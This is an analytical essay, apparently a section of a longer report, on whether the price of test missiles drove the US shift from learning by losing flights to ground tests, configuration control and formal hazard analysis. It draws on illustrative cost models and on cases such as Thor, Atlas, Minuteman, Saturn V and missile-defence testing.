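Finding a fault takes far fewer flights than proving that few faults remain. If a fault shows itself in a fraction p of flights, it will take 1/p flights on average to appear. Let f be the cost of each flight and L the additional loss when the failure happens. The average cost of finding the fault by flying is then

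K = f/p + L

Suppose engineers could first look for the fault by analysis, which costs a and finds the fault with probability q. If the analysis misses it, they will still find it by flying and pay K as well. The expected cost is therefore a + (1 − q)K with analysis and K without it, so analysis lowers the expected cost when a is less than qK.

Suppose a missile and an aircraft each cost $2 million to build, and each has a fault that shows in one flight out of five. All the numbers are illustrative. Each flight uses up the missile whether or not anything goes wrong, so f is $2 million, and L is zero because f already includes the missile. K is then $2 million for each of five flights, or $10 million. An aircraft flight costs $20,000 in fuel, crew time and upkeep, so f is $20,000. A crash adds the loss of the aircraft, so L is $2 million. K is then $100,000 for five flights plus $2 million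 for the aircraft, or $2.1 million.

An analysis with a 50% chance of finding the fault is thus worth up to $5 million to the missile's developer and up to $1.05 million to the aircraft's. The difference comes from the flights on which the fault does not appear. The missile's developer uses up an average of four missiles before the one that fails, while the aircraft's developer flies the same aircraft each time.

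| Share of flights in which the fault shows | K for the missile | K for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight | $2 million | $2.02 million |
| 1 in 5 | $10 million | $2.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $200 million | $4 million |

A missile's being expendable has almost no effect on the cost of finding a fault that shows on every flight, but in theory it greatly raises the cost of finding a rare one. In practice, no missile developer would spend $200 million to find a fault that spoils one flight in 100. A programme aiming for 90 per cent success can leave such a fault alone, whereas an air force that flies each aircraft hundreds of times can't.

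The model assumes that there is one fault, that p stays the same from flight to flight, and that one failure is enough to identify the cause. It also assumes that the repair costs the same however engineers find the fault, and it leaves out the cost of delay and of a pilot's death.

Some of these assumptions understate the cost of flying. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962), a paper based on about fifty case studies by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, reports that experts often could not agree on what had caused a major malfunction. If experts can identify the cause of only half of all failures, K doubles to $20 million for the missile and $4.2 million for the aircraft. L was also above zero for the Thors that exploded on their launch stand and closed it for months.

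Another assumption, that the cost of every flight belongs to the search for one fault, has a larger effect and makes flying look too expensive. An early missile had many faults, and its developers also wanted to learn about its range, its guidance and the way its subsystems affected one another. If they were going to fly 20 missiles anyway, the flights on which this fault stayed hidden were not wasted, and the fault costs only the one flight it spoils, or about $2 million. The aircraft's developer loses roughly the same amount, so the fivefold difference disappears. Whether an expendable vehicle makes faults more expensive to find therefore depends on how much else developers learn from each flight.

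The price of analysis matters too. Safety engineers on the F-14 fighter spent $560,000 to find 133 serious hazards, or about $4,200 each. Many of those hazards might never have destroyed an aircraft, so the average understates the cost of preventing a loss. But when analysis is that cheap, it is worth doing for both vehicles in the example above. The missile's expendability changes the decision only if the analysis costs between about $1 million and $5 million.

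### Cheaper tests before the flight

Developers could also test parts of a missile without flying it. *An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development* (Hakaneson, 1967), another RAND study, gives a method for deciding which of these tests are worth their cost. When a failed test destroys the object, Hakaneson adds the price of a replacement to the price of the test.

In Hakaneson's worked example, a missile has a guidance subsystem and a propulsion subsystem. A final test firing costs 1 unit and replacing the missile costs 7. Before the final firing, engineers can spin the guidance in a centrifuge for 0.1, run it on a rocket sled for 2, or fire the engine on a stand for 1. None of these tests is very accurate, and the stand firing passes 45 per cent of the engines that would not work in the missile.

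The early tests still save money when engineers are unsure of the design. If each subsystem has a 50 per cent chance of working, going straight to the final firing has an expected cost of 28.75 units for testing and redesign. Doing all three early tests first reduces it to 20.63. If each subsystem has a 95 per cent chance of working, Hakaneson's formula gives 4.11 units without early tests, and the best choice is to do only the centrifuge test, which reduces the cost to 3.61. The missile costs the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the engineers already know.

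Thomke (1998), in *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products*, studied a similar choice between computer simulation and real prototypes. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) explains that a new design usually has many errors, which simulation can find efficiently. As the easy errors run out, each further hour of simulation finds fewer, and designers should switch to prototypes once these would reveal more errors for the same effort. Thomke found that some chip designers switched too early, only because the time set aside for simulation had run out.

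Thomke also compared teams using electrically programmable chips, which let them try many prototypes, with teams designing chips for one specific application. The teams with many prototypes did better by a factor of 2.2, measured in person-months. Thomke attributed over 43 per cent of the difference to how the teams experimented, so more than half may have had other causes. The result still supports the argument about cost from the opposite direction, because trial and error did well where another trial was cheap.

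In a simple version of the model in *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001), the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of avoidable cost to the cost of one test. The avoidable cost is roughly what a developer would otherwise spend on late redesign. If it is $200 million, the developer should run 10 tests when each costs $2 million and 100 when each costs $20,000. In this model, making a test a hundred times as expensive reduces the best number of tests only tenfold.

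Concurrency, by contrast, raises the number of tests worth running, because it makes late redesign more expensive. If the avoidable cost rises from $200 million to $800 million, the best number of $2 million tests doubles to 20. An expensive missile in a hurried programme might therefore justify as many tests as a cheaper one in a slow programme.

### Paying for several attempts at once

Economists at RAND were meanwhile arguing that the Air Force should sometimes build more test vehicles than it expected to need. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended running competing projects through the early stages of development. Nelson thought the case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

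*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out a worked example from a 1961 paper by Nelson. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or poor. The design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

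With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two different prototypes built side by side, the chance that both are poor is 36 per cent. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months, so the second prototype saves more than it costs. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

This result depends on the price of the prototype. Building a second one reduces the chance of being stuck with a poor design by 24 percentage points, which saves an average of $12 million in later development. If the second prototype cost more than that, the Air Force would save money by building only one. Counting the value of the time saved raises the limit to $19.2 million. In Nelson's model, expensive test articles therefore discourage experiments, but a tight schedule makes developers willing to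 pay more for them.

Scherer objects that Nelson overlooked a cheaper plan, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and builds another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts, this plan costs an average of $80.4 million, less than any of the side-by-side plans, but it takes 65.7 months. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* describes the same trade-off more generally. Running tests side by side is faster, but engineers can't use the results of one test to improve another, so they run more tests.

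The Air Force chose speed for its first intercontinental missiles. Johnson describes Titan as a fully redundant system, meant to replace Atlas if Atlas failed. Scherer recalls that Schriever, at an informal meeting in the early 1960s, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. This can happen, since two prototypes are both faster and cheaper than one in Nelson's numbers, but Scherer's one-at-a-time plan is cheaper still.

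Scherer also simulated projects whose payoffs vary enormously by throwing imaginary darts at a board of 100 prizes, a few of them very large. Average profit was highest with 50 throws when each cost $6,000, and with 20 throws when each cost $8,000. Scherer acknowledges that luck had a large influence on these results, but they are consistent with the square-root formula, in which a higher price reduces the most profitable number of trials without reducing it to zero.

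### Faults that nobody thought to analyse

In the cost model, q is the chance that analysis will find a fault. It is the hardest number to estimate, because engineers have to think of a possible fault before they can analyse it.

Klein thought that analysis often missed a great deal. RAND looked at about a dozen American airborne radar programmes, almost all based on principles that engineers had understood since the Second World War. The equipment still failed in ways the designers had not expected, and in all but two programmes, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

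Klein thought nobody could predict exactly how a whole ballistic missile would work without assembling it and testing it several times. But he also thought engineers had learned a surprising amount for relatively little money from engine firings and sled tests on the ground, and that it was usually inefficient to fly a whole missile before doing them. Similarly, a preliminary model of a jet engine, costing perhaps $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study could, although serious problems might still appear after $150 million had been spent.

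The most successful programmes in RAND's case studies tested hardware early, even in rudimentary form. Klein argues for testing early and cheaply, which differs from both long analysis on paper and flying complete missiles to see what breaks.

Scherer, then at Harvard, disagreed in a comment published with Klein's paper. He guessed that less than 30 per cent of the time and cost overruns his group had studied came from technical problems that were both unforeseeable and unavoidable. He wrote that too many military programmes had begun without "a good hard look" at what engineers already knew. Klein replied that the right decision usually looks clear in retrospect, but that this does little to help people who have to decide beforehand.

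The other 70 per cent in Scherer's estimate included cases where contractors had bid too low to win the work, officials had changed their minds or programmes had run short of money, so analysis could not necessarily have caught it. Neither economist had measured how many technical faults a careful engineer could have found on paper. Scherer added that uncertainty about reliability usually remains until late in development, even when engineers settle basic feasibility early. This suggests that inexpensive early tests could reduce the number of missiles lost to basic mistakes but could not replace the long series of flights needed to measure reliability.

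Klein also saw much to gain from rushing aircraft and missiles into test, but called rushing them into production "an entirely different matter". The Air Force did both with its ballistic missiles, so L should include repairs to missiles already built. If the Air Force had waited for the early flights before starting production, it would have had fewer repairs to make, but it would have lost the same number of missiles in finding the fault.

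## What replaced learning from lost missiles, and was cost the reason?

Engineers replaced learning from lost missiles mostly with more testing, on parts and on rockets held to the ground. They also did a good deal of calculation and record-keeping, and from about 1962 the Air Force required missile contractors to analyse hazards formally. These methods arrived at different times, so the price of a missile may explain some but not others.

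### Testing parts instead of missiles

Ramo-Wooldridge's reliability targets for the subsystems were a form of analysis. Contractors could learn from them how reliable a part had to be, but not what was wrong with it. Other calculations improved performance. Johnson reports that the firm's engineers added 600 miles to Titan's range by changing its planned trajectory.

Engineers relied mainly on tests to find faults. Space Technology Laboratories, the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division, began searching for critical weaknesses with Atlas D. Its engineers stressed components "until failure was attained" and checked how well every part withstood heat, humidity and vibration. They needed new equipment for this, including vacuum chambers and vibration tables.

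All this testing used a cheaper article. A relay costs very little compared with a missile, so engineers can destroy many relays to learn how much stress they can withstand. The method also suited the faults missiles had. Test organisations in the 1950s found that electronic parts such as vacuum tubes, wires and relays caused two-thirds of failures. Mechanical parts caused about a fifth, mostly through hydraulic leaks.

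The turbopump fault behind eight failed flights in 1957 and 1958 shows how much ground tests and flights depended on each other. According to GAO, the manufacturer found the first sign of it in mid-1957, when it took apart some engines after ground test firings and saw that bearings had shifted in their mountings. A Jupiter missile failed that November. The Army put extra instruments on the next one, which failed in the same way, and traced the fault to the pump's gearbox.

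In February 1958 the Army and the manufacturer began running gearboxes in a chamber that reproduced the thin air at high altitude. They found that the low pressure above 90,000 feet caused the lubricating oil to foam, and the bearings then failed. Gearboxes with bearing retainers did much better, and the Army ordered retainers fitted on 17 March, just over a month after the tests began. Engineers diagnosed the fault without using up another missile, but they knew where to look from two failed flights.

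### Captive firings and the cost of a test stand

A captive firing needs the complete missile, so it costs more than a bench test. GAO quotes a Ramo-Wooldridge representative who listed advantages beyond saving the missile. Engineers had better instruments and more control over conditions, and could run more tests and reschedule them easily. Those advantages would have mattered even if missiles had been cheap.

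The Thor audit lets us check whether captive tests were worth their cost. In March 1960 the Air Force told a Senate subcommittee that a typical Thor cost $0.7 million to produce and an Atlas $1.9 million, which is close to the catalogue's Atlas price. The Air Force paid $1.3 million for its share of the equipment for Thor's captive-test stands, and the contractor estimated its own contribution at up to $3 million. The stands therefore cost up to roughly $4 million, about as much as producing six Thors.

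Only four of the first 14 Thors completed their powered flight, compared with half of the captive-tested Jupiters. If captive tests had raised Thor's share to half, three more flights would have succeeded. Those flights were worth $3.9 million, counting the missiles and about $600,000 for each launch. On these assumptions, the savings over 14 flights would have roughly covered the cost of the test stands. The stands came late, so the Air Force paid for them but lost much of the benefit.

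The disputed equipment cost about a third as much as one Thor. Procurement rules stopped the Air Force from supplying anything for a contractor's land that would lose more than half its value if removed. The Air Force offered to let the contractor write off 80 per cent of the price over six years, but the contractor had no assurance that its contract would last that long. In November 1956 the Air Force finally ruled that it was in the interests of national defence for the Air Force to supply the equipment.

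The Air Force and GAO disagreed about the cause of an earlier delay in hiring a firm to design the stands. The Air Force attributed it mainly to the time needed to settle technical requirements. GAO replied that the contractor had hired designers three months sooner for test stands on Air Force bases, where nobody disputed who would pay.

Officials let an argument over a sum much smaller than the price of the missiles delay the stands, which suggests that this price was not their main concern. The Army already had a stand at Huntsville, Alabama, from earlier missile programmes, so it could test each Jupiter without building a new one. This may explain the difference between the two services better than the price of their missiles, which had comparable ranges and nearly the same engine.

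### Staged flights and failure records

The flights that added subsystems in stages were still flight tests, but the early missiles were only partly equipped. Losing one destroyed the airframe, engines and autopilot, but not a guidance system. However, this plan needs more missiles than all-up testing, the later practice of flying every stage and subsystem from the first launch, so it makes more sense as a way to isolate faults than to save missiles.

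Keeping failure records was a form of analysis, but it relied on tests and flights that had already taken place. The Air Force required Atlas's main contractor to start collecting statistics on component failures in late 1955, before any Atlas had flown. It extended the rule to other contractors in 1957 and later put the data in one computer centre. Space Technology Laboratories added a system for classifying failures. Engineers could then check whether a part that failed in one missile had also failed elsewhere, and so learn more from each loss.

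### Configuration control

Configuration control is a procedure for approving each change to a design and recording which hardware includes it. The Air Force needed it to stop unrecorded changes to its missiles. Aircraft makers already had a simpler version, the design freeze, in which they stopped changing a design so that the factory could build it. Anyone who wanted a later change had to submit a formal request.

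Johnson traces the fuller method to Boeing, which assembled and tested Minuteman and had used similar controls on its aircraft. Boeing numbered every item it had to deliver, recorded the technical requirements and sent each proposed change to a board representing every affected department.

In Johnson's example, an engineer wants to raise the voltage of a missile's power supply from 5 to 7 volts. Every component that uses this power would then have to change. Before anyone makes the change, the board tells the engineers responsible for those components, and they work out what they would have to do. If the board approves the change, its records connect the new requirement to the drawings, the drawings to the hardware, and the hardware to the procedures for testing and launching it.

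This is mostly administration, with some prior analysis when engineers work out the effects of a change. It didn't give engineers a cheaper article to test. It reduced the need for fly-fix-fly and also made it work better, because engineers knew exactly which version had failed.

The Air Force introduced configuration control on Minuteman in the autumn of 1959. Atlas's control board started with a missile that flew in September 1960, and general regulations followed in 1962. Configuration control therefore spread after several years of failed flights, while the policy of heavy ground testing predated those failures.

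Between 1958 and 1960, managers found another use for it. Johnson thinks the idea probably came from Boeing, or possibly from Colonel Samuel Phillips, who ran Minuteman. The managers required engineers to estimate the cost and delay of every change, and rejected any proposal without an estimate. When the board approved a change, the government committed to paying for it. If a contractor went ahead without approval, the contractor had to pay.

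Johnson writes that configuration control was expensive, but the Air Force promoted it vigorously, partly because it let managers track costs and schedules. Cost was clearly a motive, but it was the cost of the whole programme, including factories, bases and contracts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) reports that Minuteman's project office expected to save more than $90 million in production, the price of about 40 Minutemen, and gives strong control of the missile's configuration as one reason. The magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, does not separate the savings from configuration control from those due to other management changes.

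### Formal hazard analysis

According to Jones, the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division issued the first formal system safety requirements in April 1962, as Exhibit 62-41, for contractors working on Minuteman. The Air Force Safety Agency dates the exhibit to April 1960. The earlier date is probably a mistake, because the division got its name only after a reorganisation in 1961.

In the autumn of 1962, Minuteman's director made system safety work a contract deliverable. The Air Force turned these requirements into a general specification in 1963. In 1969 it became a Defense Department standard, MIL-STD-882, which required a safety programme for everything the department bought.

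*A Guide to DOD System Safety Processes and Organizations* (Hormuth, 1977) describes the procedure as it later developed. Engineers start with a preliminary list of hazards, then examine each subsystem for component failures that could cause harm. Finally, they look for ways the subsystems could harm one another, including harm from a subsystem that is working properly. The F-14's fuel vent was a hazard of this last type.

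All of this is analysis done in advance, though its quality varies. Hormuth, an Air Force major who had worked as a safety engineer, concedes that the simplest techniques may be "wild guesses". Engineers normally start with rough judgements and calculate probabilities as the design firms up.

One way to calculate these probabilities is with a fault tree, which Boeing says Bell Telephone Laboratories devised in 1962 and Boeing then used on Minuteman. Analysts start with an event they want to prevent, such as an unintended launch, and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. If either of two unlikely failures could cause the event, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs. If both must happen and they are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two failures with a one-in-1,000 chance each give the event a one-in-a-million chance.

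Tests can't realistically confirm such a low probability. Hormuth gives one in a million, per hour or per operation, as the highest acceptable probability for a catastrophic hazard. Engineers would need about 2.3 million trials without a failure to show with 90 per cent confidence that a system meets this limit. They could run many trials of a single switch, but not of a complete missile, even if missiles were nearly free. Hormuth's limit dates from 1977, but anyone trying to rule out an accidental launch in 1962 would have faced the same difficulty.

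### Colonel Hall's case for experiment

Colonel Edward Hall, the senior rocket engineer on Schriever's staff, thought Ramo-Wooldridge's "great scientists" had the wrong kind of expertise and could not develop a missile because that was not "a scientific job". Johnson reports that Hall joined only on condition that the firm would have no technical authority over him or his contractors. Hall was not a neutral judge of the firm, but Johnson agrees that engineering experiments did more than scientific analysis to solve the reliability problems.

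The record of Atlas D gives Hall some support. Johnson counts 13 failures in its test series and a success rate of 68 per cent. Random part failures caused five, mistakes by personnel caused four, and engine problems and design flaws caused two each. Better design analysis might have caught the design flaws and perhaps the engine problems. Component tests and inspection were more likely to catch bad parts, and training was more likely to prevent mistakes. But analysts could also have recommended a design that tolerated a bad part or a mistake, so analysis might have prevented more than these four failures.

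They do suggest a reason to rely less on lost missiles even if missiles cost no more than before. When a flight reveals a design flaw, engineers can correct it in every later missile, but they learn much less when a single relay fails at random. As engineers remove the design flaws, bad parts and human mistakes probably cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so engineers learn less from each lost missile.

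Hall's argument is about experiment in general, and engineers could do most of their experiments on the ground. The argument therefore supports replacing some flights with engine firings and component tests, but not with calculation.

### Why Atlas kept flying

Atlas was already expensive when it began to fail, but test missiles made up only a small share of the ballistic missile programme's total cost. GAO put that total at about $2 billion a year in 1960.

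Money was also unusually easy to get. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the programme's top national priority guaranteed its funding before anyone had proved that the weapon would work or be worth its cost. In 1955 a committee that included Schriever removed many of the usual financial reviews. Securing construction funds through normal military procedures would have taken at least 18 months, so the committee put each year's construction into a single annual plan.

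Managers worried more about delay than about losing missiles. In the spring of 1958, when turbopumps were failing, the Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division decided it would be a mistake to suspend flights without strong evidence that an unusually high percentage of them would fail.

Such a preference could make economic sense. The programme spent $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. If a month's pause wasted just over 1 per cent of that monthly spending, it cost as much as an Atlas. Production also overlapped with testing, so missiles that would later need modifying would have piled up during a pause.

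### Other reasons for the change

#### Accidents on the ground

Jones writes that the Air Force lost five silos and at least five people in the early 1960s while testing its first ballistic missiles and preparing their sites. Investigators traced many of these accidents to poor design, operational planning and management decisions. The accidents help explain why safety work covered people and launch sites as well as the missile. They were also expensive, but the missile could be the smaller loss, because an explosion in a silo could destroy facilities worth more.

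NASA attributes the development of system safety to early losses of this kind, but its main example, the explosions of silo-based Atlas F missiles, came too late to have started it. Four of the 71 missiles exploded during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet's entry into service. The first Atlas F squadron became operational in September 1962, five months after the date Jones gives for the first safety requirements. The explosions may still have strengthened support for system safety.

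The hazards of loading propellant also gave the Air Force a reason to switch to storable liquid fuels, which can stay in a missile until launch. Scientists recommended work on such fuels in August 1957. GAO found that adding them to Titan would cost about $163 million and that the Air Force did not approve the change until November 1959. Officials said informally that a shortage of funds was the main obstacle to this safer design.

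#### Nuclear warheads

An accidental nuclear missile launch could start a war, no matter how little the missile cost. The Air Force was studying this danger before it issued its first system safety requirements. *Appendix 6.1 Fletcher Committee Report Redacted* (2016) lists several documents from the summer of 1961, including the terms of reference for a Minuteman "Flexibility and Safety Study Group", a message to Boeing about protection against unauthorised launch and a draft study of inadvertent launch.

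The danger of an accidental launch explains the interest in fault trees much better than the price of test missiles does, but it explains little about why engineers tested components on vibration tables.

#### Faults between subsystems

Engineers would have needed configuration control and system-wide hazard analysis even for cheap missiles, because a part that works well alone can still cause problems in other parts. NASA reports that many such problems went unnoticed until it was too late. But Ramo-Wooldridge reserved flights mainly for studying how subsystems affected one another, so these problems were also a reason to keep testing in flight.

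#### Solid propellants

Minuteman's solid-fuel motors had no turbopumps or liquid propellant to leak, and Johnson says the programme met its budget and schedule. Simpler hardware was part of the reason. Better management also seems to have helped, because even the liquid-fuelled Atlas, Titan and Thor-Delta became more than 90 per cent reliable as space launchers from the mid-1960s.

Solid propellant also changed what engineers could learn from ground firings. A firing burns up the propellant inside the motor, so they could not test a Minuteman on a stand and then launch it, as the Army did with Jupiter. They could fire only a sample of motors and had to make sure the rest were the same. This probably made inspection and accurate configuration records more valuable, whatever the missile cost.

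#### Control of spending

Schriever resisted rules that required a cost estimate for each technical instruction to a contractor, but gave in by November 1956. By 1964, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his financial officers described a shift from "wholesale" to "retail" administration, with a closer review of each task and its funding. This pressure to control spending explains why managers added cost estimates to configuration control. It would have existed even if the Air Force had lost no missiles in tests, since most of the money was spent on other things.

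### How much cost explains

The evidence supports the claim that cost favoured the change to ground testing. In its March 1955 policy, the Air Force gave the expense of lost missiles as a reason for captive tests, and Johnson gives the destruction of each missile as a reason to limit flights. But the Air Force also gave reasons that did not depend on price. Nobody could repair a missile in flight, its engines ran only briefly, and flight tests had not provided the data that engineers needed to improve their designs.

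Cost did not force the change. Thor's managers set the policy aside when it conflicted with their schedule, and the Air Force kept launching Atlases through years of failures; the Air Force could afford both. The price of a missile made ground tests better value, but speed often mattered more.

The evidence fits the view that formal hazard analysis arrived at the same time as expensive missiles but for a different reason. The Air Force Safety Agency dates the first quantitative system safety analysis to 1958, on Dyna-Soar, a planned piloted space glider, and attributes it to the problems of emergency, rescue and survival. The missile requirements of 1962 followed deaths, destroyed launch sites and concern about accidental launches. The cost of rebuilding those sites may well have helped persuade the Air Force, but the dangers would have been the same even if test missiles had been cheap.

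## What did later rocket programmes do when vehicles were cheap or expensive?

Rocket programmes since the early 1960s only loosely fit the idea that the price of a test vehicle determines how developers learn. If it did, builders of expensive rockets would fly rarely and prepare heavily, while builders of cheap ones would keep flying and fixing them.

### Minuteman's first flight

Thor's engineers flew seven missiles without a guidance system and then five with one before starting a series with every subsystem on board, according to Air Force / Space Digest (1964). All-up testing skips these partial flights and starts with every stage fuelled and able to fire.

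The Air Force skipped the usual component flights for Minuteman because it was so pleased with a series of tethered tests at Edwards Air Force Base, according to Time's *Defense Closing the Gap*. This took months off the test programme. On 1 February 1961 the first Minuteman flew 4,600 miles and its re-entry vehicle landed in the target area. *Cape Canaveral Minuteman Chronology 1959-1970* (2016) calls this the most successful first flight in American missile development.

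In the first tethered silo launch, in September 1959, engineers fired a full-scale missile with dummy upper stages and only a few seconds' worth of fuel, as the U.S. Air Force's *September 15, 1959* describes. So they still tested a partial missile, but on a tether rather than in a flight down the range.

All-up testing didn't end the losses. The second Minuteman veered off course in May 1961 and the safety officer destroyed it. The first one launched from a silo in Florida exploded that August. By the end of June 1962, 13 of 16 flights had succeeded.

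Price is a poor explanation for the move to all-up testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole* (1962) predicted that a Minuteman would cost about a third as much as a $2 million Atlas or Titan. That figure may be optimistic, because the writer was an Air Force information officer who also described the failed May flight as generally successful. A year earlier, the Navy had put the price of a Minuteman at $2.2 million. On either figure, the Air Force introduced all-up testing on a missile that cost about the same as Atlas or much less.

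### The all-up decision for Saturn V

NASA built the Saturn V to send astronauts to the Moon. Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* gives an estimated cost of $135 million for the first one, about 70 times the price of an Atlas, plus $45 million for the spacecraft on top.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was developing the Saturn V, planned to test it in steps. The first flight would have a live first stage under two inert ones, and the second would have two live stages. George Mueller, who had worked on Air Force missiles at Space Technology Laboratories, took charge of NASA's human spaceflight programme in September 1963 and dropped this plan within two months. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) told the NASA centres that the first Saturn V should fly with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft.

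Accounts differ on the reason. Bilstein thinks the budget played a large role. President Johnson was under pressure to keep NASA's spending below $5 billion, and the step-by-step plan would have meant four flights, an extra year and hundreds of millions of dollars. Mueller gave a simpler explanation in the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project's *Interview Transcript George E. Mueller* (1998): "You just looked at the schedule". Marshall's plan could not have put anyone on the Moon by the end of the decade. Mueller's 1963 memo mentions both schedule and budget reviews, and the two are hard to separate because every extra flight took months as well as money.

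NASA's case is probably the closest that any of these rocket programmes came to a forcing condition, because NASA could not have kept the old method, the deadline and the budget all at once. The pressure led NASA to get more out of each flight rather than to give up flying and rely on analysis alone.

Mueller had seen rockets fail at every stage, so he thought engineers "might as well go as far as you can" on each flight and find out where the problems were. Wernher von Braun, who led Marshall, recalls another argument in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. Water-filled dummy stages would have been much shorter than the real ones, which held bulky liquid hydrogen, so the test rocket would have had the wrong shape and bent differently in flight. Engineers could have filled full-sized dummies with hydrogen, but then they would have had little reason not to burn it.

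#### When all-up testing saves vehicles

A simple calculation shows how much this approach depends on work done beforehand. Suppose a rocket has three stages that cost the same, with an average of m faults each, and that dummy stages cost nothing. Suppose also that each fault ruins one flight before engineers fix it.

If each of the three stages has m faults, all-up testing takes one flight for each fault plus a final successful one, or 1 + 3m flights. Each flight uses three live stages, so the total is 3 + 9m stages. In step-by-step testing, engineers fly one live stage until it works, then two, then three. Each step takes 1 + m flights, so the total is 3 + 3m flights and (1 + m)(1 + 2 + 3) = 6 + 6m stages.

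| Average faults per stage | All-up: flights | All-up: live stages | Step by step: flights | Step by step: live stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 9 | 18 |

All-up testing always saves two flights in this model, but it saves hardware only if there is less than one fault per stage. With more faults, a bad first stage keeps destroying good upper stages. The model leaves out the cost of preparing each launch. Including it would favour all-up testing, which needs fewer flights. The model also assumes that engineers can identify the fault after each failure, which may be harder when everything on the rocket is new.

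#### The ground tests behind it

NASA therefore needed to remove most of the faults before the first flight. Its engineers and contractors fired each of the first stage's F-1 engines on the ground for an average of 650 seconds, although a flight needed only about 150. Von Braun writes that they worked out the heat, vibration and pressure each part would meet, then tested the part under somewhat harsher conditions. They also required the rocket's calculated reliability to stay above 99 per cent. They used an electronic simulator to see how the rocket would respond if it hit a high-altitude jet stream or lost an engine.

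Inspection also found faults. In June 1967, when the first Saturn V was already assembled, a contractor discovered about 80 weld flaws in a second stage meant for a later rocket. The assembled rocket's second stage had similar flaws, and workers had to take the rocket apart. A countdown rehearsal that should have lasted about a week took three weeks.

The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on 9 November 1967. Von Braun said he had not thought such a flight possible on the first try. On the second flight, in April 1968, lines feeding the igniters of the upper-stage engines failed. Mueller says engineers reproduced the problem on the ground and corrected it. The third Saturn V carried the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon that December.

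Two flights were too few to show statistically that the rocket was safe. Even if both had been flawless, NASA could have claimed with 90 per cent confidence only that the rocket was at least 32 per cent reliable. The case for putting a crew on board had to rest mostly on ground tests and on engineers' understanding of what had gone wrong in April. In Air & Space's *A&S Interview*, Mueller recalls spending about four months reviewing the decision.

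According to von Braun, NASA expected before Mueller's change to need about 20 Saturn Vs, with at least ten flights before the first crew and a landing on perhaps the seventeenth. The landing actually came on the sixth. Using eleven fewer rockets would have saved about $1.5 billion at the price of the first, though later ones may have been cheaper. Some of this saving came from flying a crew sooner, which was a separate decision from making all the stages live.

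One very good first flight is weak evidence that all-up testing was better. If the first Saturn V had exploded on its pad, historians might now describe Mueller's decision as reckless. Marshall's engineers had reasonable doubts. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V there, showed a NASA official models of the Minuteman and the Saturn V to make the point that a small solid-fuelled missile was much simpler than a huge liquid-fuelled rocket.

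### Fewer development flights

In the study for the Congressional Budget Office, Dombey also compares the test programmes of six missiles. Development flights are meant to find faults, and operational tests measure the finished missile's reliability.

| Missile | Development flights | Missiles for operational tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman I | 56 | 210 |
| Minuteman II | 20 | 171 |
| Minuteman III | 25 | 242 |
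| MX | 20 | 108 |
| Trident I (Navy) | 25 | 208 |
| Trident II (Navy) | 30 | 356 |

The figures for MX and Trident II include planned tests. The counts also depend on which flights analysts include. For example, Dombey gives 20 development flights for Minuteman II, while the Cape Canaveral chronology lists 26 by February 1968, 20 from Florida and six from California.

Minuteman II started from a working missile, which explains the drop after Minuteman I better than all-up testing does, since Minuteman I was also an all-up programme. In November 1963 engineers flew a new steering system and first-stage skirt for Minuteman II on an earlier Minuteman. The 56 flights also probably cover more than one version of Minuteman I, since its B model first flew in December 1962, before tests of the original had ended.

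Success may also have helped, because a programme that finds few faults has less reason to keep looking for them. The Air Force planned about 36 flights when Minuteman II first flew in September 1964, and the chronology describes an unbroken run of successes up to July 1966.

The Air Force planned only 20 development flights for MX, although the missile weighed 195,000 pounds, about three times as much as the first Minuteman, and had eight components that no earlier American intercontinental missile had used. The high cost of each missile may explain the small number of flights, but so may better ground tests and two decades of experience with solid-fuel rockets. The Navy's Trident missiles are evidence against the cost explanation, since Trident II was larger than Trident I and still had more development flights.

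The Air Force still set aside more than 100 missiles of each type for operational tests. Experience and ground tests seem to have replaced many of the flights used to find faults, but far fewer of those used to measure reliability.

### Missile-defence tests

The Missile Defense Agency develops systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A full test uses up an interceptor and, if it succeeds, a target missile. GAO recommended an independent review of the agency's test planning after finding that the agency had completed about a third of its planned flight tests over a decade. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the government, produced the resulting study, *Independent Assessment of Missile Defense Agency Processes for Flight Test Planning* (Buontempo, Hong and colleagues, 2022).

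The reviewers couldn't isolate the cost of flight tests, but they found that total test-related spending rose by an average of $32 million a year, or 3.7 per cent of the annual average. That implies average spending of about $865 million a year. The agency flew about 8.8 tests a year from fiscal 2010 to 2019, so it spent very roughly $98 million per flight test. This figure probably overstates the cost of a flight because the money also paid for ground tests, though it may exclude the cost of some interceptors.

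Defense Daily reports a GAO finding that an interceptor's design problem emerged after production had begun. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. As with Thor and Atlas, overlapping production with testing made a fault more expensive.

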